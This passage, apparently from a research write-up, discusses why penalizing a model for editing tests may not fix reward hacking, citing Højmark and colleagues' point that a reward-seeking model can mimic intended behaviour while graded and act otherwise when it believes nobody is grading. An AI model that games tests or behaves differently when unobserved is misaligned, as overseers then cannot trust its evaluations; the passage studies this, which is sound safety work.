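The experiment didn't vary the number or kind of checkers, so it can't show whether more varied ones would have reduced the gap. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that correcting misbehavior would be enough. A reward-seeking model can act exactly like one with the intended goal while a grader is watching. Penalizing it for editing tests may teach it only that this grader penalizes edited tests. Even a perfect grader wouldn't determine what the model does when it believes nobody is grading.
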